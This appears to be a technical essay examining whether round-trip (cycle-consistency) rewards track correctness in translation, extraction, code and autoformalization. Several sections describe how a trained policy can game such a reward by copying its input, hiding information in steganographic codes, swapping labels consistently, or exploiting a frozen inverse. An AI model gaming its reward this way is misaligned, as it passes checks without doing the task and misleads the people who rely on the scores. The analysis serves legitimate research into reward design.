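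Real models are not coherent, so the return trip can add information. The ingredients of a reaction largely determine its product, so a coherent model that proposes ingredients for a product and then predicts their result should usually recover the original product. Before round-trip training, ChemDFM did so 3.2% of the time and LlaSMol 53.5%. Some of the failures may come from formatting, since the tasks use differently prepared collections of reactions, but a model that fails on 97% of these trips is hardly using one joint distribution.

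A round trip therefore gives new evidence about the output only when the two directions disagree. In the favourable half of the table above, the forward map gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, by 7 to 3. If both answers were equally common overall, a coherent inverse would also have made the original more probable from the wrong answer. Instead, the actual inverse made the original six times as probable from the right answer as from the wrong one.

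Disagreement can also make things worse, as the unfavourable half of the table shows. It helps when the return task is easier or the model has seen more of it in training. Writing a sentence from triples may well be such a task, since it is closer to ordinary writing than extracting triples is.

The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that the inverse stays frozen, that $\beta$ is 1 and that the reward has no format bonus. It also treats each input separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every input, so sharpening on inputs where the model is mostly right could improve its answers on others.

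### Recoverable information can still be wrong

We can also ask what the reward measures across the whole dataset. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ between inputs and outputs is the number of bits that an output reveals about its input. An inequality that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003 bounds it from below:

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;H(X)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)\right]$$

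$H(X)$ is the entropy of the inputs, the average number of bits needed to identify an input. It depends only on the data, so raising the average log-likelihood reward raises a lower bound on how much information the outputs carry about the inputs. With the division by $L$, this holds exactly only if the originals are equally long. The gap between the bound and the true value shrinks to zero as the inverse approaches the best possible predictor of inputs from outputs.

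The inequality has no term for correctness. Consider a dataset of four equally common sentences, one for each combination of whether a clinic opened or closed in 1987 and whether it treats children or adults. Identifying a sentence takes two bits. Suppose the frozen writer has a 0.95 probability of recovering from the triples whether the clinic opened or closed. It copies the patient group faithfully when the triples include it, and otherwise guesses with a 50% chance of being right.

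| Extraction | Bits the triples really carry | Minimum according to the frozen writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both facts right | 2 | 1.93 |
| Patients missing | 1 | 0.93 |
| "Opened" and "closed" always swapped | 2 | −2.32 |

The true information reveals the omission, but it is the same for the right triples and the swapped ones, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. The frozen writer's score is lower for the swapped triples, but it would rise back to nearly 2 if the writer learned the swap too. The meaning of the triples therefore comes from what the writer learned before round-trip training.

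### Labels swapped in both directions

Researchers have worked out the precise mathematical form of a swap like this for images. CycleGAN, a 2017 system, translates between two collections of images without matched pairs. It trains one network for each direction, penalising outputs that don't look like members of the target collection and round trips that don't return the original image. In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) studied the networks that meet both requirements perfectly.

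Let $G$ and $F$ be a perfect pair, with $G$ on the outward leg and $F$ on the return. Let $\varphi$ be a reshuffling of the inputs that leaves their distribution unchanged, such as swapping two kinds of input that are equally common. Moriakov and colleagues prove that applying the shuffle before $G$ and undoing it after $F$ gives another perfect pair:

$$\varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x))))=\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x))=x$$

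Shuffling leaves the collection of outputs unchanged but attaches them to different inputs. A proof of the converse shows that any two perfect pairs differ by exactly one such shuffle. There are therefore as many perfect solutions as shuffles, and they all have the same training loss.

Suppose an extractor turns notes about knee injuries into database records, a writer turns the records back into notes, and left and right knees are equally common. If the extractor swaps the sides and the writer swaps them back, every note returns intact and the records contain the usual number of left knees, but every side in the database is wrong. With ten equally common digits, there are 3,628,800 ways to map each digit to a different one or to itself without repeats. All of them can get perfect round-trip scores, but only one is right. Unequal frequencies can in principle reveal a swap, but if 51% of the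 notes are about left knees, the swap only changes that share to 49% in the records.

By Moriakov and colleagues' theorem, the cycle term does not settle which MR image belongs to which CT scan. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) still write that it "resolves this ambiguity" in *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis*, where they turn CT scans of the brain into synthetic MR images. Their networks add the input image to the output, which favours results that keep the anatomy in place, and this may do more than the cycle to select a sensible solution. They also compared their results with real MR images, which would expose a shuffle, but they had only nine test images.

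One possible remedy is to penalize any change to the image. Moriakov and colleagues show that this penalty can be weak. For a shuffle whose inverse doesn't stretch distances, the loss rises by at most twice the penalty weight times the average distance the shuffle moves an image, so shuffles between similar-looking images raise the loss only slightly. In language model training, the KL penalty plays a similar role, penalizing the swap of "left" and "right" if the reference model rarely made it. A frozen inverse that reads the two words normally also penalizes the swap.

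The other remedy is a few known pairs. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that under certain conditions one pair is enough to fix the whole mapping. Earlier work had matched many labelled subsets separately, which makes shuffles much harder to hide but requires a label on every example. Their theorem asks for four things:

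- The translated inputs have the same distribution as the real outputs.
- The map is invertible, which is what a cycle penalty encourages.
- Each coordinate of the input affects only some coordinates of the output, in a pattern that lets us single out each input coordinate by the outputs it affects. Among maps that meet the other conditions, training picks the one with the fewest such dependencies.
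- At least one input comes with its true output.

The sparse dependencies rule out most shuffles, leaving only those that reorder the coordinates or transform each one separately. Matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number, and the known pair then eliminates the rest with probability one. For example, in one dimension, if the inputs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$, the mirror map $x\mapsto 2\mu-x$ leaves the curve unchanged, so comparing distributions cannot detect it. But the map moves every point except $\mu$, so one randomly drawn example whose correct position is known will almost certainly reveal it.

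Shrestha and colleagues say that, in practice, up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 by 128 pixels. I wouldn't expect one pair to be enough for text. The theorem covers smooth maps between continuous spaces, where a mapping that is wrong somewhere is wrong almost everywhere, but a mapping between words can swap two of them and get the rest right. In the digit example, a single labelled 4 fixes only the 4 and leaves 362,880 ways to match the other nine digits. Similarly, the swapped knees would go undetected unless the labelled notes mentioned a knee.

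### Copies and hidden codes

A copy of the input carries as much information about it as any output can. The KL penalty discourages copying, but the closed-form optimum shows how it can fail. Suppose the reference model copies its input one time in a million, the frozen inverse recovers the original from a copy with near certainty, and the best genuine output gives the original an average log-probability of −1 per token. With $\beta=0.04$ and a reward averaged over tokens, the genuine output's weight is at most $e^{-25}$, or about $1.4\times10^{-11}$. The copy's weight is $10^{-6}$, about 70,000 times larger. If the genuine output instead scores −0.22, as the full clinic extraction did, its reference probability is multiplied by $e^{-5.5}$, or about 0.004, and the copy's weight is far smaller by comparison. The risk of copying is therefore greatest on tasks where even good outputs are hard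 to reverse.

A format gate is the usual remedy for copying when input and output share one notation. When a model has to describe a molecule in prose, Kong and colleagues argue that copying is naturally discouraged, because a return prompt with a molecular formula where the description should be gets a low likelihood. They also propose penalising textual similarity between input and output. That penalty would suit summaries better than chemistry, where a reaction often leaves most of a molecule unchanged.

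Hidden codes are harder to detect than copies because the output looks normal. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map generated from it was plain grey there, but the photograph reconstructed from that map had the dots in the right places.

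The forward network had stored the missing detail in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. When Chu and colleagues added random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, it changed the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine variation, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over a couple of pixels or more had little effect, so the detail was not stored in the map's visible roads and buildings.

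They also edited a tree into a grass field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph reconstructed from it had both trees.

The cause is a mismatch in how much information the two sides can hold. Many photographs share the same map, because a map doesn't record details such as the colour of roofs. The cycle penalty requires recovering the exact photograph, which is impossible unless the map contains hidden information. Sentences and triples have the same mismatch, since triples record facts and not wording. Four triples can appear in 24 orders, which can carry about 4.6 bits, so an extractor could use the order to signal which of 16 phrasings the original sentence used. The triples would all be true, but the model would be trained to use a useless code. In other tasks, the content itself can become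 the code. For example, a verbal description of a model's internal activations may be implausible but still allow them to be reconstructed well.

In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the return network became easier to steer with faint signals as training went on. Freezing the network would prevent this. But Chu and colleagues also tested a trained return network that they kept fixed, and for virtually any map, they could find small changes that made the network produce a photograph of their choosing. A frozen inverse can therefore still have quirks for a policy to find, although finding them by sampling text is much harder than by following gradients through an image.

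A more direct defence is to change the output in ways that shouldn't affect its meaning before sending it back. Engineers can shuffle the triples, standardise the spelling or have another model paraphrase a description. Chu and colleagues instead suggest giving the network a separate channel for detail that doesn't belong in the output, so that it doesn't have to encode that detail in the output. For text, the inverse model would receive the original's wording separately from its facts, which requires care because the wording can reveal the facts.

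*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) claims more for the cycle than these results support. One network explains a certificate, a formal proof object about a system's behaviour, in ordinary language, and a second network rebuilds the certificate from the explanation. A program then measures what share of the rebuilt facts were in the original (precision, which the paper uses to measure soundness) and what share of the original facts were recovered (recall, which it uses for completeness). Having two scores is useful because they separate invented facts from omitted ones. But the paper also says that "the cycle enforces soundness by construction", since an invented state in the explanation would appear in the rebuilt certificate. That is true only if the second network reproduces what the explanation states. If it has learned to drop states that are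 rare in real certificates, or to read some of them as part of a code, the explanation can contain a false statement and still get a perfect score.

### An inverse that fills the gap from memory

The clinic in the running example is invented, so a writer given no triple about children can restore the word only by luck. But given the sentence "Marie Curie, born in 1867, discovered polonium", an extractor that leaves out the birth year produces only (Marie Curie, discovered, polonium), and a language model may well have memorised the year. If the reconstruction includes a birth year, it will probably be the right one, and the omission won't be penalised. The model might even turn a wrong triple with 1876 back into 1867.

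The likelihood score makes this problem worse because the inverse map doesn't have to generate the mention of a birth year itself. It scores the original text word by word, and once it reaches "Marie Curie, born in", it can predict the year from memory. Suppose it gives 1867 a probability of 0.97 with the triple and 0.90 without it. The difference in log-probability is 0.07. The missing "children" in the clinic example made a difference of 4.4, about 60 times as much. GRPO would still favour the complete extraction if nothing else differed, but noise within a group can easily hide such a small difference.

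Under GRPO, subtracting the score that the inverse gives the original without any triples has no effect. The subtraction is meant to count only information from the triples, but this score is the same for all outputs in a group, so subtracting the group's mean already removes it.

Making the fact impossible to remember does work. Before training, a program can replace Curie with an invented name and 1867 with an arbitrary year throughout the sentence. The writer can then recover the year only from the triples. Another option is to count only the tokens that carry the facts, such as the year. This keeps the easy words from diluting the difference, though the writer can still rely on memory. Search training must similarly block information that bypasses the step it is supposed to reward.

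Famous entities also distort measurement. The value of $s$ for omissions will be high on a test set full of well-known people and low on a company's private records. An extractor and writer could therefore pass a round-trip check on encyclopedia articles for reasons unrelated to the quality of the triples.

### Outputs that are supposed to lose something

A good summary of a long report leaves most of it out, so nobody can rebuild the report from it. A bloated summary that keeps every minor detail gives a better reconstruction, so $s$ exceeds $r$ in the counting formula. If 60% of the summaries are good, and good ones pass a reconstruction test 20% of the time while bad ones pass 60% of the time, only a third of those that pass are good.

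*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has 19 language models turn a number between 0 and 100 into a probability word, such as "likely", and then turn the word back into a number. Each model makes 150 round trips. Even a model that uses its words with perfect consistency will miss some numbers, because there are fewer words than numbers. It could map 73 to "likely" and "likely" to 70 without making a mistake. The paper calls this unavoidable error a quantization floor. If five words each covered 20 points of the scale and the model always returned the middle of the range, the average error would be 5 points.

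Four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral-7B, failed to beat the baseline error of 25 points that one would average by ignoring the word and always answering 50. For such tasks, a model's error is informative only when compared with the floor. Using the raw error as a training reward would push a model towards ever finer gradations of "likely", including ones that human readers don't distinguish.

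The reward favors easily reversed answers, which causes a milder distortion in tasks with several valid outputs. In one of Kong and colleagues' retrosynthesis examples, the reference answer lists only an ester that reacts to form the target acid. Their trained model lists the same ester and adds sodium hydroxide, the base that would bring about the reaction. Including the base makes the product easier to predict. A chemist might prefer this answer, but an exact-match test marks it wrong.

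For summaries and other lossy outputs, the return step should recover only part of the original. With a summary of a report, for example, the return step can be to answer a set of questions that any good summary should answer, with a length limit so that the summary can't score better by including everything. Someone has to decide which questions matter, and that decision is a form of supervision.

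## Does round-trip success track correctness in practice?

Discussions of round-trip evidence often conflate the claim that better models score higher on round trips with the claim that a given model's outputs are more likely to be correct when the round trip recovers the input. A training reward needs the second claim to hold, because GRPO compares several outputs from one model for the same input.

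Round-trip scores can correlate with accuracy across models even if, within each model, a successful round trip is no more likely to involve a correct extraction than a failed one. Suppose three models extract triples correctly from 40%, 60% and 80% of sentences, and their round trips succeed at the same rates, but within each model wrong extractions return the original sentence as often as correct ones. Accuracy and round-trip score correlate perfectly across the three models, but rewarding successful round trips would not favour correct extractions in any of them.

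### From free websites to language models

In the early 2000s, people often judged free translation websites by translating a text into another language and back. Specialists thought this was a bad test but had published little evidence. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, ran four texts of about 100 sentences through five online systems. Across the 20 text-system pairs, the correlation between the BLEU scores of the forward translation and the round trip was −0.04 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). With another measure of matching words, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers considered far too low to be useful.

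He blamed word-for-word translation. When a system couldn't analyse a sentence, it translated the words one at a time, and much the same words came back. Babelfish turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into "tit for tat". The opposite also happened, when an acceptable Italian version of "Select this link to look at our home page" came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

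Somers's one reservation about his result was that matching words raise the score on both measures, even in garbled sentences. He wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) reports that Aiken and a colleague (2010) collected such ratings, and that those for round trips correlated positively with those for one-way translations.

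Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, traced the old negative findings to copying. Older systems often left unknown words untranslated, which lowers the forward score but raises the round-trip score, since the word comes back intact. Zhuo and colleagues trained older-style statistical systems and ran them in two versions, one that copied unknown words and one that dropped them. Across six translation directions, the correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and between 0.99 and 1.00 without it.

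A few extreme systems are probably why these figures are so close to 1. For German to English without copying, the correlation was 1.00, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the systems, was 0.20.

The neural systems that replaced statistical ones copy about half as many words, and most of the words they copy are names that both languages spell the same way. Moon and colleagues also found that round trips were about equally informative for both kinds of system when scored on meaning instead of wording.

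The direction of the trip matters, though. Zhuo and colleagues used round trips to predict the forward scores of five systems in each of ten translation directions. To judge English-to-German translation, for example, we can translate English text into German and back, or German text into English and back. The average correlation was 0.58 for the first kind of trip and 0.86 for the second. This makes sense because in the second trip the English-to-German system produces the final text, which we can compare directly with the original German. A round-trip reward for English-to-German translation has to use the first trip, which is the weaker predictor.

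The newest evidence on large language models comes from *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026). In this study, models translated English texts into seven languages and back, and another model counted and weighed the errors in the result. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, compared with −0.09 for a multilingual mathematics benchmark. But the comparison covers only six configurations (three models, each with and without extended reasoning), and LMArena votes reflect the quality of answers in general, not of translations.

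Skorobogat and colleagues concede that recovering the original text doesn't prove the intermediate translation was correct. To test how much this matters, they built a separate set of idioms, ambiguous words and other text that is easy to mistranslate, and found that models ranked much as they did on the main benchmark. But both rankings come from round trips, so comparing them can't detect mistakes that round trips miss.

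They also read the texts and saw that stronger models often preserve an awkward intermediate phrase when translating back instead of repairing it. They find this reassuring because the flaw stays visible. But the same behavior can hide mistranslated idioms. If a model translates an idiom literally and then translates the result back literally, it will restore the original idiom perfectly, as Babelfish did.

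Round trips can miss bad grammar in a similar way. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on round trips through 29 languages and, separately, on detecting grammatical errors that linguists had written to be hard to spot. Models that translated competently were often near chance on the grammar test. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the typical mistake was to accept an ungrammatical sentence. Such a model could write ungrammatical Finnish and translate it back accurately, and comparing the two English texts would not reveal the errors.

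### Describing code and writing it again

Code allows a stricter comparison because unit tests can check whether the rewritten program works. Allamanis and colleagues define the *round-trip correctness* of a piece of code as the share of its round trips in which the rewritten code passes all the tests. They estimate it from three descriptions of the code, with one rewrite from each.

They compared this score with the share of problems that seven models solve at the first attempt from the usual human-written prompts. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation was 0.90. On ARCADE, which covers data science, they were 0.96 and 0.81. The result also held among three models of equal size, so model size doesn't seem to explain it. But these correlations are across models, so they don't show whether a model's best descriptions are the ones that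 lead to working code. A model that programs well will rewrite code well in either case.

One reason the score can be misleading is that the context may give the code away, as a function name like `is_palindrome` does. Allamanis and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the model gets when an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement.", replaces the description, and they call the difference the *forward lift*. On HumanEval, Gemini Nano 2 and one version of PaLM 2 had nearly the same round-trip score, 18.9% and 18.3%. Their lifts were 3.7 and 9.8 points, so most of Gemini Nano 2's successes evidently needed no description.

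Weak tests are another problem. When Allamanis and colleagues sampled code from open-source projects, they could delete about 40% of the fragments without making any test fail. They discarded these fragments because even an empty rewrite would have passed.

The choice of similarity measure matters too. In a version of the task where the model describes an edit and then applies it, Gemini Pro reproduced the exact edit 12.9% of the time and Gemini Nano 2 did so 5.2% of the time. Their BLEU scores were almost the same (73.7 and 72.3) because most of the code doesn't change in an edit and matches automatically.

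In the same task, a round trip could be a fairer test of a description than comparison with a human label. In one example, the human comment was a request for the programmer to check whether a program had finished, but the recorded edit replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1". Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions that correctly mentioned the replacement and led back to the exact edit, but their BLEU scores against the irrelevant comment were close to zero.

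### Are the outputs that return the right ones?

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether round-trip scores track translation quality, using human ratings of individual translations. A combination of several round-trip measures correlated with the ratings at 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German, accounting for about 5% and 20% of the variation in the ratings. COMET-QE, a learned model that estimates quality without a reference translation, had correlations of 0.47 and 0.64. Adding the round-trip scores to it raised these only to 0.48 and 0.67.

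We would expect a gap like the one between these figures and the 0.9s if much of the model-level correlation comes from general ability. Even 0.22 and 0.44 may overstate how well the round trip would work as a reward, because the ratings cover many sentences, some of which are easier to translate in both directions.

The mathematics experiment by She and colleagues comes closer to what GRPO needs because they compared solutions to the same problem. Choosing the solution that most often led back to the hidden number raised Qwen3-4B's average from 68.4% to 77.7%. For code, Allamanis and colleagues give examples but no overall figure. In one example, which they chose by hand, Gemini Pro described the same fragment three times. The description that included an important condition led to working code, while the one that omitted it and the one that was wrong did not.

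### Laws turned into logic

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) studied individual outputs in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules into logical formulas. For each rule, the model writes a formula, describes it in English, and then writes a second formula from the description alone. A logic solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

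The solver compares the two formulas, which avoids comparing differently worded sentences, but it never checks either formula against the original rule. Suppose the rule is "Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing lights unless a median separates them from it." If the first formula omits the exception, an accurate description of that formula will omit it too, and so will an accurate second formula. The two formulas then match, so the rule passes. In fact, if the description and the second formula are always accurate, every first formula passes, even if it is wrong.

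The check can still be informative about the first step, because a rule that is hard to formalise from the description was probably hard to formalise from the original. In one of two tests of this, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model judge whether the English description had drifted from the original rule, meaning that it was unrelated to the rule or contradicted it. Before any repair, the model judged that the description had drifted for 15.1% of the rules that passed the check and 24.1% of those that failed.

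Second, one of the researchers read 25 rules with their formulas, without knowing which had passed, and found minor flaws in 1 of the 14 that passed and 3 of the 11 that failed. The other 8 failures were therefore false alarms about the first formula. The difference in flaw rates could easily be due to chance. If we scattered four flawed formulas at random among the 25 rules, at least three would land in the failing group about 21% of the time.

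### When the check becomes the target

In all these studies, the models were under no pressure to pass the check when they produced their outputs. Amrollahi and colleagues also repaired the rules that failed, which shows what such pressure can do even without training. A language model reads the rule, the description and both formulas, then identifies the first step that went wrong. The system redoes that step and any later ones, retrying up to three times or until the formulas match. For comparison, the researchers also tried restarting the whole process.

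| Rules | Model | Passing without repair | Starting over | Targeted repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

GPT did worse with targeted repair because it almost always identified the first step as the faulty one. When Claude made the diagnosis and GPT did everything else, pass rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

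These are large gains in passing the check. We can see whether the descriptions also became more faithful to the rules by adding up the published counts for the four targeted-repair runs in the table.

| | Before repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules that pass | 258 of 453 | 378 of 453 |
| Drift among rules that pass | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Drift among rules that fail | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| Drift among all rules | 19.0% | 17.7% |

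Repair made 120 more rules pass but reduced the number that drifted by only six. Claude's diagnoses for GPT did slightly better, with 65 more passes and seven fewer cases of drift. The model that judges drift is noisy, so it may have missed some improvements. The repair procedure may also explain why drift fell so little. Claude most often blamed the last step, in 55% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 60% for wildlife rules. Redoing that step changes only the second formula, so a rule can pass while the first formula, the one a user would want, stays the same.

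Repair made more rules pass the round-trip check but improved faithfulness very little. Comparing passing and failing rules would miss this, because the check seems to be a better guide after repair: failing rules drifted twice as often as passing ones, up from 1.6 times as often before.

The same problem is larger when round-trip success is a training reward, because correlations measured before training reflect the mistakes that models ordinarily make, while training favors any output from which the input can be recovered. Freezing the inverse model keeps it from learning to repair errors on the return trip, but the policy can still find other shortcuts, such as copying. Zhuo and colleagues ranked groups of three to five ordinary translation systems by their round trips and found correlations with true quality between 0.17 and 0.58. After they added two systems that copied unknown words,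 the correlations fell to between −0.30 and −0.40.

They recovered a strong correlation, between 0.92 and 0.98, by sending each system's translations back through all the competing systems and averaging the scores. This suggests using other models as the inverse map during training, so that the policy can't score well by exploiting a quirk of just one. But Allamanis and colleagues deliberately used the same model in both directions, because one model's descriptions may confuse another. An unfamiliar inverse could therefore misinterpret a correct output and penalise it.

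## What has round-trip training done for translation between languages?

Most of the techniques used in round-trip training come from machine translation, where text in one language is plentiful but translated pairs are often scarce. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) introduced the simplest, *back-translation*, in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. To improve an English-to-German system, they machine-translated German sentences into English and added the resulting pairs to the ordinary training data. The system thus learned to write German from sentences written by people, though the English paired with them might be clumsy. This raised BLEU by 2.8 to 3.7 points between English and German and by 2.1 to 3.4 points from Turkish to English.

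As with the triples extractor earlier, a mistake on the machine-written side leaves the translator that made it unchanged.

### Adding a judge of the sentence in the middle

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, sent a score back to that translator. They trained an English-to-French and a French-to-English system together, with a separate language model for each language to judge fluency. An English sentence $x$ with French translation $y$ earns the reward

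$$r=\alpha\,\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)+(1-\alpha)\,\log p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)$$

The first term is high when $y$ looks like natural French, and the second is high when the return translator can recover the English from $y$. The outward translator is trained on this reward with reinforcement learning. The return translator is trained to make $x$ more probable given $y$, which amounts to back-translation with an outward translator that keeps improving.

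The language model is there because reconstruction alone doesn't require the middle sentence to be French. But Xia and colleagues set its weight, $\alpha$, to 0.005, so the fluency score would have to fall by 199 points to cancel a one-point rise in the reconstruction score. Training on real sentence pairs probably did more to keep the middle sentence in French. Both translators had already learned from 12 million pairs in one experiment and 1.2 million in another. Real pairs also made up half of each batch at first, and they were phased out gradually. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) points out that the method needs translators with some initial training, because reinforcement learning can't explore usefully from a random one.

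A judge of the middle text can have more influence if its score isn't just added to the round-trip score. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) rewrote informal sentences as formal ones and negative reviews as positive ones. A classifier scored the style, the return model scored how well the content survived, and the reward was a weighted harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a copy of the input scores 0.99 for content and 0.02 for style, while a real rewrite scores 0.10 and 0.90. A plain average slightly favors the copy, 0.505 to 0.50, but their weighted harmonic mean favors the rewrite, 0.12 to 0.09.

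In the smaller of the two experiments by Xia and colleagues, dual learning clearly helped:

| System (BLEU) | English to French | French to English | English and back | French and back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 1.2 million pairs | 25.32 | 22.27 | 28.28 | 32.63 |
| With back-translation | 25.63 | 23.24 | 30.07 | 34.54 |
| With dual learning | 28.73 | 27.50 | 48.94 | 50.38 |

The French-to-English score matches that of an ordinary system trained on all 12 million pairs (27.49). But the round-trip scores rose by 20.7 and 17.8 points, while translation quality rose by only 3.4 and 5.2 points.

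One example suggests an explanation for part of the difference. Before dual learning, the system translated "The majority of the growth" as "La plus grande partie de la croissance", which was translated back as "Most of the growth". Afterwards, it wrote "La majorité de la croissance", and the translation back into English recovered "The majority". Both French versions are fine, but the second earns a better reconstruction score because it uses the French word that resembles "majority".

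It is also unclear how much the reward contributed. Xia and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for the outward translator and 0.02 for the return translator. The reward multiplies the outward update and can be large for a whole sentence, so the real gap is smaller than a hundredfold, but much of the improvement could still have come from the back-translation half of the method. The back-translation baseline in the table doesn't settle this, because its synthetic pairs came from a fixed translator.

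*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes a Microsoft system that used dual learning, a form of round-trip training, on Chinese text and a related method on real translated pairs.

### Translation without any pairs

Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) used no translated pairs in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*. Their model trains on back-translations from its previous version, and three additions make up for the missing pairs.

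- A word-by-word dictionary provides the first translations. Lample and colleagues obtained it from single-language text too, by an earlier method that matches up the two vocabularies. It gives words roughly the right partners from the start. A round trip can't do this, since it succeeds just as well if two words swap meanings in both directions.
- *Denoising* teaches the model to write each language. The model restores a sentence after a program has dropped about a tenth of its words and moved the others by up to three places. Without the noise, the model soon learns to copy its input word by word, which works equally well on random words.
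- A second network tries to tell from the model's internal representation which language a sentence came from, and the model learns to prevent it from succeeding. This pushes English and French sentences into the same internal space, so that the part of the model that writes French can work from either.

The resulting system scored 32.8 BLEU on Multi30k, a set of short image captions, and 15.1 on English-French news. The news score was about the same as that of the same kind of system trained on 100,000 translated pairs. Lample and colleagues had no reference translations, so they also used round-trip BLEU to choose their model's settings.

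### Round-trip rewards for languages with little data

Attia and Fikri had a much better starting point, NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), a family of models that already translates between 200 languages. They used the versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They took 6,000 English sentences from a translated collection and discarded the translations. The model translated each sentence into another language and back, and the reward measured how closely the two English versions matched, using chrF++ and BLEU.

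To see whether the translations themselves improved, they compared them with human translations of a separate test set. The table gives the chrF++ scores from English into each language:

| Model and language | Before | Back-translation | Unsupervised method | Round-trip reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600M, Central Aymara | 24.38 | 27.34 | 24.85 | 28.13 |
| 600M, Wolof | 20.73 | 23.57 | 19.89 | 23.96 |
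| 600M, Russian | 48.80 | 53.31 | 51.70 | 52.79 |
| 600M, Friulian | 45.75 | 47.38 | 48.96 | 47.61 |
| 1.3B, Central Aymara | 26.01 | 28.61 | 28.21 | 28.73 |
| 1.3B, Wolof | 24.73 | 26.35 | 27.72 | 26.66 |
| 1.3B, Russian | 50.10 | 55.46 | 55.14 | 55.16 |
| 1.3B, Friulian | 49.41 | 51.72 | 46.43 | 50.76 |

The "unsupervised method" is Lample and colleagues' method, applied to NLLB. Its results vary widely, and it made two of the eight cases worse.

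The round-trip reward and back-translation both improved scores in all eight settings. Across the four languages, both methods gained about 3 points over the starting model. The round-trip reward scored 0.2 points higher than back-translation for the smaller model and 0.2 points lower for the larger one. With one score per setting and no error bars, these differences are too small to show that either method is better.

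Attia and Fikri describe their method as particularly effective for very low-resource languages. This is true of percentage gains, but Russian, by far the best-resourced of the four languages, gained the most points at both model sizes (4.0 and 5.1). Its COMET score also rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86.

Much of the improvement seems to come from omitting less of the source text. When asked to translate a message about a weekend in a nearby canyon that was "not the beach, but it's not a forest either", the original model translated only the part about the weekend, while the trained model included the rest. Comparisons of the English back-translations with the originals also suggest this. On BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, recall (how much of the original comes back) rose by an average of 0.065 across the four languages, while precision rose by only 0.025.

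A round trip should catch this sort of mistake, since a sentence missing from the translation can't reappear when it is translated back. Training was less successful at fixing mistakes of meaning. The trained model's Russian says that the canyon is "also a forest", the reverse of the source text. In a Friulian example about a dog owner who keeps dog treats on hand, the model translated the treats as houses before training and as bells for dogs afterward. These errors are visible in the English back-translation, so the reward could have penalized them.

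Attia and Fikri also checked whether the translations had turned into nonsense that was easy to reverse. They scored them with Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on one language. The average log-probability rose by 0.14 to 0.27 in all four languages, which is reassuring. But the averages lie between −15 and −20, whereas random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give −10.8 per token, so these can't be ordinary per-token averages. Even a fluent sentence can leave out half the message, as the original model's canyon translation did.

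Translation quality climbs fairly steadily over 8,000 training steps, but at two sentences per step, the model goes through the 6,000 training sentences fewer than three times. The training curves don't show where the gains would stop in a longer run, or whether the reward would keep rising after they did. The training and test sentences also come from the same collection, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the kinds of text in it.

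### Which leg of the trip learns?

Attia and Fikri write that they train the model "on the back-translation phase". Taken literally, this means that the updates apply to the tokens of the English back-translation, and the intermediate translation is only an input. If so, the gains may not come from the reward's intended effect, which is to make translations more likely when they return the original.

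The method samples four English versions from each translation, and these form a natural group for GRPO. If GRPO groups them this way, the reward might not measure the quality of the translations at all. For example, if a translation into Wolof leaves out the last sentence, all four English versions will probably lack it too, and subtracting their average reward cancels the penalty for the omission. Training would favor the best English version of a bad translation without making the bad translation less likely.

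The paper's pseudocode instead lists one return sentence and one reward for each translation, which would suit an update that compares translations. Neither the pseudocode nor the equations specify which sentence's tokens the update changes, so the paper leaves unclear which translation direction the reward trains.

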